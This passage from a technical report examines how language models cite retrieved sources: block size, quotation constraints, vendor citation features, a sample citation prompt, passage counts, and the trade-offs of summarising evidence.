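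Matching statements by the amount of cited text may also make single-sentence labels look worse than they are. Among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, a model with single-sentence labels had to give at least eight citations, while a model with eight-sentence labels needed only one. Statements with so many citations may be unusually difficult.

Another of their tests avoids the matching problem, though not the bias in precision. They chose the best block size for each dataset on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. F1 rose from 0.520 with single-sentence labels to 0.675 for Llama-70B, and from 0.631 to 0.732 for GPT-OSS-120B. A builder can easily repeat this kind of test on a sample of real questions, since it requires only new labels.

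While labeling 200 statements themselves, Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond the cited text when citations were one or two sentences long. When citations were 16 or more sentences long, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. They call this an impression, and they did not measure how long people take to check citations of different lengths. The best length for readers remains an open question.

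### Asking for exact quotations

A model can also be told to copy out its evidence. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested this with a system called FullCite. After every claim, the model has to give the ID of a document and a word-for-word quotation from it. They compared three versions:

- In the prompt-only version, the model receives the rule and nothing enforces it.
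- In the constrained version, a program limits the model's choice of each next token, so that it can write only valid IDs and words that appear in the document.
- In the repaired version, the model writes freely. If a quotation is slightly wrong, a program replaces it with the most similar text from the same document.

In one case, the model misquoted the document's "culturally responsible" as "culturally responsive". The constrained version would have rejected this quotation and restarted the answer, while the repaired version would have corrected the word.

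The researchers tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on BioASQ (biomedical questions), ExpertQA (questions from 32 fields), and a filtered version of ASQA. The models received documents already known to contain the evidence. The table gives two F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, first for choosing the right documents and then for quoting the right text.

| Version | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
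|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.87 / 12.80 | 58.08 / 6.18 | 56.42 / 5.56 |
| Constrained | 74.59 / 55.11 | 43.37 / 17.35 | 65.80 / 27.23 |
| Repaired | 80.98 / 61.87 | 49.25 / 24.23 | 53.92 / 28.44 |

In all three versions, the model was much better at choosing a document than at quoting the right part of it. With the prompt alone, it rarely quoted the right text. Missing citations probably explain most of the low document score on ASQA, because those questions came with fewer than two documents on average, so the model had little to choose from.

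Repair greatly improved Qwen3-8B's quotations on all three datasets. With Gemma-3-12B, it raised the quotation score on ASQA from 12.42 to 41.80 but lowered the score on BioASQ from 28.84 to 20.90.

The ASQA gains also came with many more refusals. If the model failed to produce a valid citation after several attempts, the program refused to answer. This happened for 41.7% of ASQA questions in the repaired version and 56.6% in the constrained version, compared with 0.2% for the prompt alone. Many users would prefer an answer with an imperfect quotation.

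The models also cited documents near the start of the prompt more often than later ones. On BioASQ, where each question had five documents, 81.8% of the citations in the prompt-only version went to the first two. Yeginbergen and colleagues didn't test larger models, which may well do better on all these measures.

For most systems, having the model name a block and a program copy the text is safer. This prevents misquotation, and the model has fewer tokens to write. Asking the model for quotations makes more sense if the reader needs an exact phrase and a program can check it against the source.

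### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI's guide separates the source ID, such as "block5", from the locator, such as a page or a range of lines. The ID should stay the same whenever the system uses that source. In general, the model should write only the ID, and the application should work out the location and display it. According to OpenAI, mixing the two too early leads to more formatting errors. However, the guide allows line ranges in a citation if the application needs them.

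OpenAI also recommends a marker made of the word "cite" and the source ID, enclosed and separated by special characters that ordinary text does not contain, so that a program can easily find the citations. The marker closely resembles the ones used to train OpenAI's models. An unfamiliar format causes more errors, especially if the task is difficult or the model has little room to reason before it answers. OpenAI's guide gives no measurements of how much these recommendations help, and other companies' models may have learned other formats.

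The guide lists what a citation prompt should define: the exact marker, where citations go, when to cite and when not to, how to cite several sources, which formats are forbidden, and what to do if support is missing. The 2023 instruction lacked the last item, and even OpenAI's own sample prompts omit it, although they forbid invented IDs and outside knowledge.

OpenAI's sample prompts also reverse one of the 2023 rules by telling the model to cite every source that supports a point, instead of the smallest sufficient set. If the sources conflict, the model should cite both sides and describe the disagreement. Citing every source gives a careful reader more evidence, but the citations take longer to check.

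Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers a built-in citation feature instead of a recommended prompt. According to its documentation page *Citations*, developers send the documents separately from the question and switch citations on. The software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, adds its own instructions to the prompt, and converts the model's citations into pointers to ranges of characters or pages in the original text. Developers who want longer units can supply their own blocks, which the software does not split.

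The feature therefore relies on software around the model as well as a prompt. That software copies the cited text from the document, so the user doesn't pay for the model to write it out. It also prevents some errors that a prompt can only discourage. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a code tutorial dated 2024 that also covers newer models, states that the feature will not cite a document or location that the developer did not provide.

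A valid pointer can still lead to text that does not support the claim, and some claims may have no pointer. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for output only in JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. It advises developers to ask for one line per item and check that each has a citation.

*Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 2025) described the feature as new on January 24, 2025. Anthropic (2025) said in its announcement that the feature outperformed most systems that developers had built themselves and raised recall by up to 15%, a best-case figure from the company's internal tests. Endex, a financial software company quoted in the announcement, reported that its rate of invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. That is plausible for formatting errors, which software can rule out, but it is little evidence of how often the cited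 text supports the claim.

### A complete prompt

The prompt below combines these ideas for a current instruction-tuned model. It keeps most of the 2023 rules but adds rules for missing and conflicting evidence, and it does not require a citation in every sentence. The model cites blocks of about four to eight sentences, and each block keeps the same ID from one question to the next. The single example shows only the format, so it uses far fewer tokens than a demonstration with its own passages. Nobody has tested this exact combination, so a builder should try it on a sample of real questions first. The program fills in the words in curly brackets.

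```
Answer the question at the end, using only the passages
below. Some passages may be irrelevant. If the question has
more than one reasonable meaning, answer each of them. Write
two to six sentences of plain prose.
```

HOW TO CITE
- Every passage starts with an ID. To cite a passage, put its
  ID in square brackets at the end of the sentence it
  supports. Give each ID its own brackets.
- Add a citation to every sentence that states a fact from the
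  passages.
- Do not add a citation to a sentence that only introduces the
  answer or follows from sentences you have already cited.
- Cite a passage only if it shows that the sentence is true,
  not just because it is about the same subject.
- If one passage is enough, cite one. If a sentence needs
  several passages together, cite them all, up to three. If it
  needs more than three, split the sentence.
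- Copy IDs exactly. Never make one up, and do not add page
  numbers, links or a list of sources.

IF THE PASSAGES ARE INCOMPLETE OR DISAGREE
- If the passages answer only part of the question, answer
  that part and say which part they don't answer. Do not
  fill the gap from memory.
- If they answer none of it, write "The passages do not
  answer this question." Add nothing else.
- If passages disagree, report each version with its own
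  citation.

EXAMPLE OF THE FORMAT (invented facts, not for your answer)

The Halden bridge opened to trains in 1911 [k52]. Cars could not use it until the city added a road deck in 1934 [k17][k80].

PASSAGES
{ID} | {title} | {text}
{ID} | {title} | {text}
{ID} | {title} | {text}

QUESTION
{question}
```

A prompt for one of OpenAI's models should use the company's own marker instead of square brackets. A user who wants all the evidence for each claim can change the rule about citing a single passage.

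When the answer arrives, the program finds the bracketed IDs, checks that each one was in the prompt, and turns it into a link to the passage. If an ID wasn't in the prompt, the program can remove it or ask the model again. This check catches invented IDs, but a reader or an entailment model has to judge whether a real passage supports the sentence that cites it.

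## How many passages to put in the prompt

Adding passages to a prompt gives the model more of the answers, because lower-ranked passages contain facts that the top ones lack. But most of the extra passages are irrelevant, which makes the useful ones harder to pick out.

### What each extra passage adds

Gao and colleagues measured the first effect by applying their correctness scores to the passages themselves. On ASQA, for example, they calculated the share of short answers that appeared anywhere in the top-ranked passages, and called it retrieval recall.

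| Top passages | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 50.7% | 24.7% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 56.8% | 31.6% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 70.3% | 49.7% | 19.3% |
| 100 | 78.4% | 65.6% | 31.8% |

The gains from adding passages shrink quickly. On ASQA, passages 2 to 5 add an average of 5.4 points each, passages 6 to 20 add 0.9 each, and passages 21 to 100 add 0.1 each. The gains shrink more slowly on QAMPARI because the items on a list usually appear in different passages. Users who ask for lists therefore benefit more from a long prompt than users who ask for one or two facts.

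Retrieval recall is a rough ceiling on the answers a model can take from its passages. It may be too high, because an answer such as a year counts as found even if it appears in a passage about something else. A model can also exceed it by answering from memory. ChatGPT scored 38.3 on ASQA with no passages, and 12.0 on ELI5 with five passages that contained only 9.6% of the reference claims.

A better retriever can help more than a longer prompt. For the Wikipedia questions, Gao and colleagues compared two dense retrievers, GTR (used in the table) and the older DPR. On QAMPARI, GTR's top five passages contained 31.6% of the answers, while DPR's top 20 contained 30.4%.

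### What models did with more passages in 2023

Two of the models in the 2023 study, GPT-4 (with a window of 8,000 tokens) and ChatGPT-16K (16,000 tokens), had room for 20 passages. Each cell below gives correctness, then citation recall.

| Model | Passages | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 41.3 / 68.5 | 22.2 / 25.9 | 14.2 / 44.0 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 43.1 / 72.0 | 26.8 / 26.2 | 15.7 / 49.5 |
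| GPT-4 | 20 | 44.4 / 73.0 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 18.3 / 48.5 |
| ChatGPT-16K | 5 | 36.1 / 76.2 | 21.1 / 20.7 | 14.4 / 44.6 |
| ChatGPT-16K | 10 | 36.7 / 75.3 | 23.4 / 21.6 | 14.4 / 45.5 |
| ChatGPT-16K | 20 | 36.1 / 73.7 | 26.4 / 19.4 | 15.9 / 43.4 |

With more passages, GPT-4 improved both scores on all three datasets, but it used only a small part of the new evidence. On ASQA, going from 5 passages to 20 made another 13.5% of the answers available, but GPT-4's correctness rose by only 3.1 points.

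More passages did not make ChatGPT-16K's answers more correct on ASQA, and its citation recall fell by 2.5 points. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that more passages did not help the model is too strong for QAMPARI, where its recall-5 rose by 5.3 points, not far below GPT-4's gain of 7.4. Its lists grew from an average of 4.9 items to 7.6, and the share of correct items hardly changed. Its citations got slightly worse there between 10 and 20 passages.

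Answer length may explain part of the difference between the datasets. ChatGPT-16K's answers to ASQA questions averaged only about 24 words, compared with 40 for the standard version of ChatGPT. An answer that short has little room for a second interpretation of an ambiguous question, even if many passages support one, whereas a list can grow to include more items.

Each of these settings had only one run, so a difference of a point or two means little. GPT-4's gains in correctness are more convincing because they appear at every step on every dataset.

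### Finding evidence, using it and citing it

A wrong or badly cited answer can have three causes: the retriever did not find the evidence, the model did not use it, or the model did not cite it properly. ChatGPT's results with the passages that Gao and colleagues selected for containing the reference answers help to separate these causes. The researchers selected five passages per question as follows:

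1. Score each of the top 100 passages by the share of the reference answers it contains.
2. Take the five passages with the highest scores.
3. Go through the other 95 and try each one in place of each of the five. Make the swap that most increases the share of answers in the whole set.

The third step matters because the five passages that rank best individually may all contain the same answer. The final five passages contained as many of the answers as all 100 did. The table shows ChatGPT's results with them on ASQA.

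| | Top five retrieved | Five chosen with the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers present in the passages | 56.8% | 78.4% |
| Correctness of the response | 40.4 | 48.9 |
| Citation recall | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| Citation precision | 72.5 | 72.7 |

Better passages raised correctness by 8.5 points, so finding evidence was part of the problem. But even with only five passages in the prompt, ChatGPT's correctness was about 30 points below what the answers in those passages allowed. Some of this gap may come from the instruction to be concise, and some from answers that appeared in a passage by coincidence, but much of it is probably a failure to use the evidence.

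ChatGPT's citation recall on ASQA hardly changed, so missing evidence was not the main reason for its bad citations there. On ELI5, recall rose from 51.1 to 57.8, though scores varied more between runs. If a system gives correct answers with poor citations, a better retriever is unlikely to fix the citations.

The same experiment shows how much room there is to improve ranking. The best single passage among the 100, chosen using the reference answers, contained 63.8% of the ASQA answers on average, more than the retriever's top five combined. No real system has access to the reference answers, but a second program can reorder the retriever's results more carefully before they go into the prompt. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) describes this approach, called reranking, which retrieves a large set of passages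 to avoid missing relevant ones and then keeps the best few. It cites earlier controlled studies in which irrelevant text did the most damage when it closely resembled the relevant text. Passages from a single scientific article often resemble each other closely.

### The token budget of a 4,000-token prompt

The estimates below break down the use of ChatGPT's 4,096-token window on ASQA. They assume 150 tokens per passage, 12 more for its number and title, and 300 for the new answer.

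| Part | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passages for the question | 750 | 1,500 |
| Passages in the two demonstrations | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Numbers and titles | 180 | 360 |
| Instruction and questions | 150 | 150 |
| Example answers | 200 | 200 |
| New answer | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 3,080 | 5,510 |

Counting the demonstrations, each extra passage per question adds about 490 tokens to the prompt instead of 160. By this estimate, six passages would fit comfortably and seven would just fit. But leaving a margin was sensible, because ELI5 answers are about twice as long as ASQA answers and some web text takes more tokens per word.

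Without demonstrations, about 22 passages would have fitted into the same window, though ChatGPT may not have gained much from the extra ones.

One compromise that saves tokens is to put fewer passages in the demonstrations than in the real question. The GPT-4 runs with 20 passages almost certainly did this, since three sets of 20 passages alone would have taken about 9,000 tokens, more than GPT-4's context window could hold.

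### The citation task at 128,000 tokens

By 2024, many models had context windows of 128,000 tokens, enough for several hundred passages. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of long-input task, including answering questions from ASQA and QAMPARI with citations. It used the same retriever as the 2023 study and filled the prompt with as many top-ranked passages as would fit in 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. It used 100 questions from each dataset and averaged correctness and citation quality into one score.

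| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 45.4 | 46.7 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.2 | 45.9 | 44.8 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.7 | 49.4 | 48.1 | 40.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.8 | 32.2 | 28.3 | 26.3 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.3 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 29.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.3 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same or slightly lower when the prompt contained sixteen times as much text. The retrieval figures for ASQA suggest that the shortest prompt already had room for most of the passages that were likely to help. The scores are also averages, so a fall in citation quality can cancel out a rise in correctness.

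The open models' scores on the citation task fell sharply as the input grew longer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.3 with 8,000 tokens of input and 2.9 with 128,000. Over the same range, its score fell from 100.0 to 95.2 on looking up single facts planted in a text, and from 70.8 to 59.5 on questions with short answers and no citations. A model that still answered well and only left out its citations would score higher than 2.9 on the citation task, so Llama's answers must have got worse too.

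Claude scored low for a different reason. Yen and colleagues read its responses and found that it often answered the question without the required citation markers, and sometimes refused because of copyright concerns. A prompt better suited to Claude might have recovered many of the points it lost.

They also found that, across models, scores for correct answers and valid citations were only weakly related at 128,000 tokens. A builder therefore can't choose a model for cited answers by its score on a simple search test. All the models in the table are now about two years old, and newer ones may well do better at this length.

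### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on citations often still uses short prompts. *VeriCite*, for example, gave its models the top five passages and two demonstrations, as in 2023. Most studies that vary the number of passages find that results peak or level off between 10 and 20.

*MAVIS* (2025), the closest of these studies to the citation task, is a benchmark of questions about images, with long answers that cite their sources. With full-passage prompting, going from 5 documents to 25 made the answers longer and up to 4.2% more informative. The scores for how well the sources supported the answers peaked at 15 documents, with a gain of 8.4%, and then fell slightly. Fluency tended to fall with more documents. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and its scores for support correlated closely with human ones (0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision).

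*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) reports that scores plateaued at 10 passages on tests without citations. Beyond 10, scores dropped sharply on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the model began to return blank answers. Another model might not do this, so the drop is weaker evidence than the plateau.

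The number of documents also seems to matter, apart from the amount of text. The Decoder, a news site, describes an experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem with 2,417 questions. Each came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four were relevant. The researchers removed some irrelevant paragraphs and lengthened the remaining documents to keep the total length the same, and performance still depended on the number of documents. Two 3,000-token prompts are therefore not equally difficult if one contains 20 passages and the other five long ones.

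*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) identifies retrieval as the main weakness. The retriever had to search a whole collection of scientific papers for the evidence needed to answer each question. When a question identified its paper only by a short phrase, such as "In the BERTSUM paper", the top 10 results included all the necessary evidence 48.0% of the time. A longer description of the paper's subject raised this to 60.0%, but real users rarely provide one. Better reading can't make up for missing evidence, so a longer list of results, a better retriever or a second search could still help in this setting.

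In 2023, by contrast, ChatGPT failed to use much of the evidence it had. The two studies' questions and scoring differ too much to show how far models have improved, but the results suggest that the best number of passages has to be measured again for each new model.

### The order of the passages

Models don't use every part of a long prompt equally well. Earlier researchers found that models often overlooked facts in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". Yen and colleagues tested this in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens by placing the relevant passage, or the item to look up, at six evenly spaced positions. The models generally did best when it was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

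In contrast, Yeginbergen and colleagues found that their two small models mostly cited the first documents in the prompt. Their prompts were much shorter, and a model can cite one passage too often while still using the others. Even so, the two results don't establish one best order.

*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* tested a remedy for "lost in the middle" with 100 passages and found it ineffective to put the best passages first and last and the weakest in between. Leaving out the weakest passages is simpler and saves tokens.

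When several passages come from the same document, keeping them in their original order may be more useful than sorting them by rank. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* orders the paragraphs from each paper this way and marks where text is missing. Without these markers, a model might read paragraph 9 as the continuation of paragraph 5.

That system also showed the model each paper's title and abstract. In one version, about 44% of the citations were to these, because the abstract often paraphrased the answer. The benchmark's reference evidence excludes abstracts, so these citations could never count as correct. The prompt now forbids citing titles and abstracts and requires every answer to cite at least one body paragraph. Builders who add background text to a prompt should decide whether the model may cite it.

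### Why shorten evidence when the window is long

Now that context windows are long, lack of space is rarely a reason to shorten evidence, for example with summaries or snippets. Twenty full passages take only about 3,000 tokens. The remaining reasons to shorten them are to remove distracting text and to save money.

The computation needed to read passages grows at least in proportion to their number, and the system repeats it for every question. One hundred passages take up about 15,000 tokens, five times as many as 20 passages. On ASQA, the extra 12,000 tokens make at most 8.1% more of the answers available, and a model will use only some of them. Very long prompts also need expensive hardware. Yen and colleagues could not run some of the larger open models at 128,000 tokens on eight H100 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

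For a current model, 10 to 20 full passages is a reasonable starting point, preferably chosen by reranking a larger set. A builder can then adjust the number by testing perhaps 100 real questions with reference answers, running each question with 5, 10, 20 and 50 passages in the prompt. For every prompt, the builder records whether the passages contain the answer, whether the response includes it, and whether the citations support it.

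If the answers are often missing from the passages, the system needs more passages or a better retriever. If they are in the passages but not in the responses, adding more text will probably make the responses worse, and the builder should try fewer passages or a stronger model. If the responses are right but the citations are wrong, the number of passages is probably not the main problem, and it makes more sense to change the citation instructions or check the citations in a separate step.

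## Replacing passages with summaries or snippets

A 100-word passage may contain only one sentence that helps answer the question. If a separate model call shortens each passage first, the main prompt can hold more sources with less irrelevant text. In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested both summaries, which restate a passage in fewer words, and snippets, which are spans taken from it.

### From a passage to a short version

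Both methods follow the same steps:

1. The retriever ranks the passages as usual.
2. ChatGPT receives the question and one passage with its title, and returns a short version. The program repeats this in a separate call for each passage.
3. If ChatGPT returns the word "irrelevant", the program drops the passage.
4. The other short versions go into the main prompt in place of the full passages, each with a number and a title.
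5. The model writes the answer and cites these numbers.

Each summary or snippet comes from exactly one passage, so the program can show the reader the original text behind every citation. The record of which passage it came from is called a source link.

The summary prompt sets a limit of 50 words and asks ChatGPT to try to keep the important dates, numbers and names. The snippet prompt asks for a span that can answer the question, edited where necessary so that it makes sense alone. If the useful sentence in a passage about the Great Barrier Reef mentions only "the reef", for example, the snippet should give its full name. A snippet is therefore not always a word-for-word quotation, and a wrong guess about what "it" or "he" refers to puts an error into the evidence. (In the code for the study, Gao and colleagues call the snippet method "extraction".)

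On ASQA, the short versions averaged about 17 words, a sixth of the length of the passages. Ten of them take up about 250 tokens, less than two full passages, and their numbers and titles add about 120 more. In a prompt with two demonstrations, the sources need about 1,100 tokens with ten short versions per question, compared with about 2,400 with five full passages per question.

Dropping passages that the model labels "irrelevant" saves more space, but the labels can be wrong, partly because the model reads only one passage per call. For the question about the coup in Kinshasa, the model may well drop the document that names the city as the capital because it doesn't mention a coup. The answer can still be right, but its citations can no longer include all the evidence.

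*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this kind of loss as the main obstacle to extracting evidence. A model that doesn't understand the retrieved text well enough may filter out key clues, so the paper trains a model to reason about the text before extracting anything. A builder who can't train the model can ask it for a sentence or two of reasoning before it judges each passage, or can keep the doubtful ones.

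### What ChatGPT gained and lost

The table compares five full passages with ten short versions. Length is in words, except on QAMPARI, where it is the number of items in the list.

| Dataset | Sources in the prompt | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Full passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 40 |
| ASQA | Summaries | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 | 50 |
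| ASQA | Snippets | 41.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 | 43 |
| QAMPARI | Full passages | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| QAMPARI | Summaries | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| QAMPARI | Snippets | 24.5 | 22.9 | 24.9 | 7.2 |
| ELI5 | Full passages | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 92 |
| ELI5 | Summaries | 12.5 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 90 |
| ELI5 | Snippets | 14.3 | 50.4 | 45.0 | 100 |

On ASQA, summaries raised correctness by 2.9 points but lowered citation recall by 4.7 and precision by 10.7. Snippets lowered recall and precision more, by 8.3 and 15.1 points, and raised correctness by only one point, not much more than the variation between runs.

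On QAMPARI, all three scores rose with both summaries and snippets. Short versions may suit lists because each item is only a name. For example, a snippet that connects Gong Li with a film title contains everything needed to support listing that film.

On ELI5, citation recall barely changed. Citation precision fell by two points with summaries and five with snippets, but it also varied by about five points between runs of the full-passage prompt. Gao and colleagues conclude that shortening the passages improved correctness but reduced citation quality on both ASQA and ELI5. Their results support this well for ASQA but only weakly for ELI5.

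### Smaller models with ChatGPT's summaries

Four open models with context windows of 2,000 tokens could fit only three full passages, so they had more to gain from summaries or snippets. Two of them, Vicuna-13B and Oasst-33B, were instruction-tuned. Each table cell gives correctness, then citation recall, on ASQA.

| Model | 3 full passages | 10 summaries | 10 snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 31.9 / 51.1 | 43.2 / 52.7 | 42.1 / 53.4 |
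| Oasst-33B | 34.8 / 36.2 | 40.9 / 45.5 | 40.1 / 45.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 26.9 / 10.6 | 33.3 / 19.6 | 31.3 / 18.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.0 / 19.5 | 33.1 / 34.7 | 30.9 / 31.4 |

With summaries, Vicuna-13B's correctness rose by 11 points and its recall did not fall. Recall rose by 8 to 15 points for the other three models. ChatGPT's loss on this dataset is therefore not a general effect of shortening passages.

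With summaries, Vicuna-13B was about as correct as ChatGPT (43.2 and 43.3), although it had been 8.5 points behind when both used full passages. This is probably because ChatGPT wrote the summaries. It had already picked out the parts of each passage that answered the question and removed much of the rest, so Vicuna only had to combine the results. Using a strong model to write summaries makes sense if a weaker one has to write the final answer, for example because the weaker one runs on the builder's own computer. But the gain doesn't show how well Vicuna would do with its own summaries.

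On ELI5, summaries made the same four models worse. Vicuna-13B's correctness fell from 10.0 to 4.9 and its citation recall from 15.6 to 9.7. Its answers shrank from 70 words to 33. The other three models' answers also shrank by about half, but ChatGPT's did not.

Gao and colleagues don't explain this, but the models may have run out of space in the context window. The sixfold reduction applies to ASQA, and summaries for "how" and "why" questions were probably closer to the limit of 50 words. Thirty summaries of that length, ten for the question and ten for each of the two demonstrations, come to about 2,250 tokens, which is more than the window holds. Snippets did not cause the problem, and Vicuna-13B's recall on ELI5 rose to 27.2 with them. A program that uses summaries or snippets should therefore count the tokens in each prompt instead of relying on an average.

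### Why the scores changed

When summaries replaced passages, ChatGPT had ten sources instead of five, a filter had removed some irrelevant text, the sources had lost detail, and the answers became longer. The study didn't test these changes separately, but some of its other results help to judge their effects.

The number of sources probably explains little. Going from five full passages to ten on ASQA barely changed ChatGPT-16K's correctness and lowered its citation precision by only 1.5 points, though the comparison is rough because that model's answers are short.

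Removing irrelevant text seems to matter more, at least for weak models. With three full passages chosen because they contained the reference answers, Vicuna-13B scored 42.5 for correctness on ASQA, almost the same as with ten summaries.

Longer answers may account for part of the gain in correctness, because ASQA's score doesn't penalize wrong answers. On ASQA and QAMPARI, the methods rank in the same order by length and by correctness. On ELI5, summaries didn't lengthen the answers and barely improved them, while snippets made them both longer and better. But a model with more evidence also has more to write about, so the better sources may have made the answers longer.

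The researchers attribute the weaker citations to lost detail. Whether this can explain them depends on which text the entailment model received. The paper describes giving it the title and text of each cited passage and mentions no separate rule for runs with summaries, so the scores very probably measure support from the original passages. If so, a claim that faithfully restates a summary can still be unsupported because the summary left out a detail.

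One of the passages about raw cookie dough shows how. It says that people who contract salmonella could start to feel ill within a couple of hours of eating contaminated food, and that it can sometimes take a day or two. Suppose the summary reads "Salmonella symptoms start within a couple of hours of eating contaminated food", and the model writes:

*Symptoms of salmonella begin within a couple of hours [1].*

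| Text given to the entailment model | Does it establish the sentence? | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Original passage | No, because it can take a day or two | 0 | 0 |

The summary kept the number, as its prompt requires, but omitted the exception. Someone who felt ill the day after eating raw dough might wrongly rule out salmonella. The answering model could not have detected the omission because it was not given the exception. An instruction to keep conditions, exceptions and words such as "may" or "about" would address this kind of error, though the 2023 study didn't test such an instruction.

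### What happens when the source link is missing

In 2023, every short version had a source link. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined methods with and without one. The study compared the full text with five ways of shortening it:

- Reranking reorders the passages and keeps only the best ones.
- Sentence extraction copies the sentences closest in meaning to the question.
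- Extract-cluster-rewrite (ECR), Mody's own method, groups sentences that are nearly the same and keeps the most relevant one from each group. A citation of that sentence counts as a citation of the whole group.
- RECOMP, a model trained to summarize retrieved text, writes a new and much shorter text.
- LLMLingua-2, another trained model, decides for each token whether to keep it. The result is a string of original words with gaps.

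One fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote all the answers. The comparison covers 944 ASQA questions with the top five passages from ALCE, and 976 questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers, which averaged 4,672 tokens. Each method had to shorten the sources to a half, a quarter, a tenth and a twentieth of their length.

Mody scored citation precision twice, first against the shortened text that the model had read and then against the original sources. For reranked passages, extracted sentences and ECR, the program knew the source of every piece of text. It had no such record for the output of RECOMP or LLMLingua-2, so it had to search for one:

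1. Rank the original sentences by the words they share with the shortened text.
2. Give the ten most similar sentences to an entailment model, one at a time.
3. Accept each sentence that establishes the shortened text by itself.
4. If there is none, give the citation a precision of 0.

These are the results on ASQA with a target of one quarter:

| Method | Share of text kept | Correctness | Precision against shortened text | Precision against source |
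|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reranking | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sentence extraction | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ECR | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| RECOMP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

A high score for RECOMP means little if it is judged against its own summaries, because a model that repeats a one-sentence summary will nearly always agree with it. RECOMP would look like by far the best method on that measure. For the question "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", the model answered 34 and cited document 1, which gave the same number. Document 1 was RECOMP's summary, and there was no record of where its number came from.

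In another case, the model wrote that the documents did not name a killer and cited a summary containing the same claim. The summarizer's failure to find a name was thus used as evidence that the documents didn't contain one. Mody calls the general problem "attribution laundering", where agreement with a machine-written text is treated as support from a source.

The low score of 0.12 reflects failed searches and errors by the entailment model as well as claims that the sources don't support. The search found a source for only about 41% of RECOMP's text on ASQA. It could miss a source sentence that used different words, and it had to miss any summary that combined facts from two sentences, because no single sentence would support the whole summary. Mody didn't measure how much each problem contributed to the low score, and no human checked the scores.

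The gap is more certain than its size. RECOMP's precision against the source stayed between 0.08 and 0.15 when the entailment model in the search was made more or less strict. On a sample of 100 ASQA questions, Mody replaced the entailment model with TRUE, which ALCE uses, and got a precision of 0.78 against the summaries and 0.14 against the sources. But all these checks used the same search for the ten most similar sentences, which may have missed good sources.

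ChatGPT kept a citation recall of 68.9 on ASQA in 2023 when each summary came from a single known passage, so RECOMP's results may not apply to summaries in general. The two studies used different models and judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the missing source links are the most obvious reason RECOMP did so much worse, and a builder can avoid that problem by summarizing passages one at a time.

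### How much of the answer survives

RECOMP's summaries were also much shorter, at about 8% of the original text compared with a quarter for the other methods. When sentence extraction had to cut the text to a similar length (6%), its correctness was 0.15, about half of RECOMP's 0.29. A summary can combine several facts in one sentence, whereas extraction has to keep or drop each sentence whole.

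On ASQA, citation precision with extraction stayed between 0.42 and 0.49, while correctness fell from 0.32 when extraction kept half of the text to 0.15 when it kept a twentieth. Monitoring only citations could therefore miss the loss of half of the correct answers.

Reranking had high precision because it kept only 20% of the text of five passages, so the prompt normally contained just one passage. The model could hardly cite the wrong passage, but it also lost whatever the other four contained. On QASPER, where the sources were parts of one paper, reranking lowered precision from 0.48 to 0.39 at the same 20% target. ECR had a clear advantage over ordinary sentence extraction only on QASPER with half of the text kept, where its precision was 0.42, compared with 0.35 for extraction.

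### Removing words and sentences

LLMLingua-2 keeps only original words, so a program could in principle record where each one came from. Mody's setup did not record this, which partly explains the score of 0.10. But dropping words from sentences also damages the answers.

Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, tested the original LLMLingua with Mistral-7B, limiting the shortened prompt to 350 tokens. To measure grounding, they split each response into claims and had Claude 3 Haiku compare every claim with the original text. Each cell gives the score with the full text, then with the shortened text.

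| Task | Answer quality | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
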